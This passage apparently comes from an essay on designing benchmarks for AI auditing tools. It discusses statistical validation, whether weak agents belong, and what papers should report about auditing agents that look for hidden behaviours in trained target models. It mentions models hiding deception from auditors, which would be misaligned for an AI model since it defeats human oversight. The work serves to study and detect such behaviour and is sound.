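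One simulation should compare two identical tools. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* provides such a model for imaging. If the planned analysis finds a significant difference in much more than 5% of simulated benchmarks, it leaves out some source of variation, probably the choice of agents or behaviors. Researchers can also run the same check on real audits by entering one tool twice under different names.

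### Should weak agents count?

One could object that small models don't belong in such a benchmark, because real auditors will use the strongest agents available, and those may need different tools. Barez and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent with diverse tools would make it difficult for a model to hide deception. Such an agent might get nothing from a tool that only helps weak agents think of obvious questions, but it might be able to use one that returns complicated output.

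This is a good argument against averaging weak and strong agents and presenting the result as a forecast. If the claim is about the strongest agents, the main score should come from them. But today's strong agents will be weak by future standards, so leaving out small models doesn't solve the problem. Testing agents with a range of strengths at least shows whether uplift grows or shrinks as agents improve.

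Suppose a tool adds 1.0 logits for agents with a solo skill of −1, 0.7 for agents at 0, and 0.4 for agents at 1. Extending this trend suggests an uplift of 0.1 for an agent at 2. But with only eight agents, the slope of −0.3 would be uncertain. Its standard error would be about 0.2 if the agents' solo skills had a standard deviation of 1 logit and the invented V(TA) held. The trend might also change when agents acquire a new ability, such as reading long feature lists without getting distracted. Gemini's results in CHIVE showed that solo skill alone is a poor guide to uplift.

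Weak agents are also useful as anchors and for simulations because they cost less to run. The strongest agents solve more targets through chat alone, so a benchmark for future audits needs new, harder targets at least as much as it needs stronger agents.

### What a benchmark paper should report

- The claim, including the populations of agents and tasks to which it applies, and whether the analysis treats each as fixed or random. Hillis and Schartz complain that radiology papers too often leave this out.
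- The exact package of each tool, including filters, instructions and any language model inside it, and the targets its developers used for tuning.
- The version, scaffold, budget and dates of use for each agent.
- How the researchers made each target, how often it shows its behavior, and what side effects the training had.
- Which combinations of agent, tool and target they ran, how many times, and which runs failed for technical reasons.
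- Success rates for every agent, tool and behavior, with the result of each run available for download.
- Results from the control arms, how often agents used each tool, and how much computation they spent.
- The grader's error rates in each arm, and how often agents reported a behavior in targets that had none.
- The variance components and generalizability coefficient, with intervals.
- Two standard errors for each uplift, one for new runs with the same agents and targets and one for new agents and behaviors.
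- Results for the anchors, with reused and new targets shown separately.
- Which decisions the researchers made before seeing the results, and how many versions of each tool they tried.
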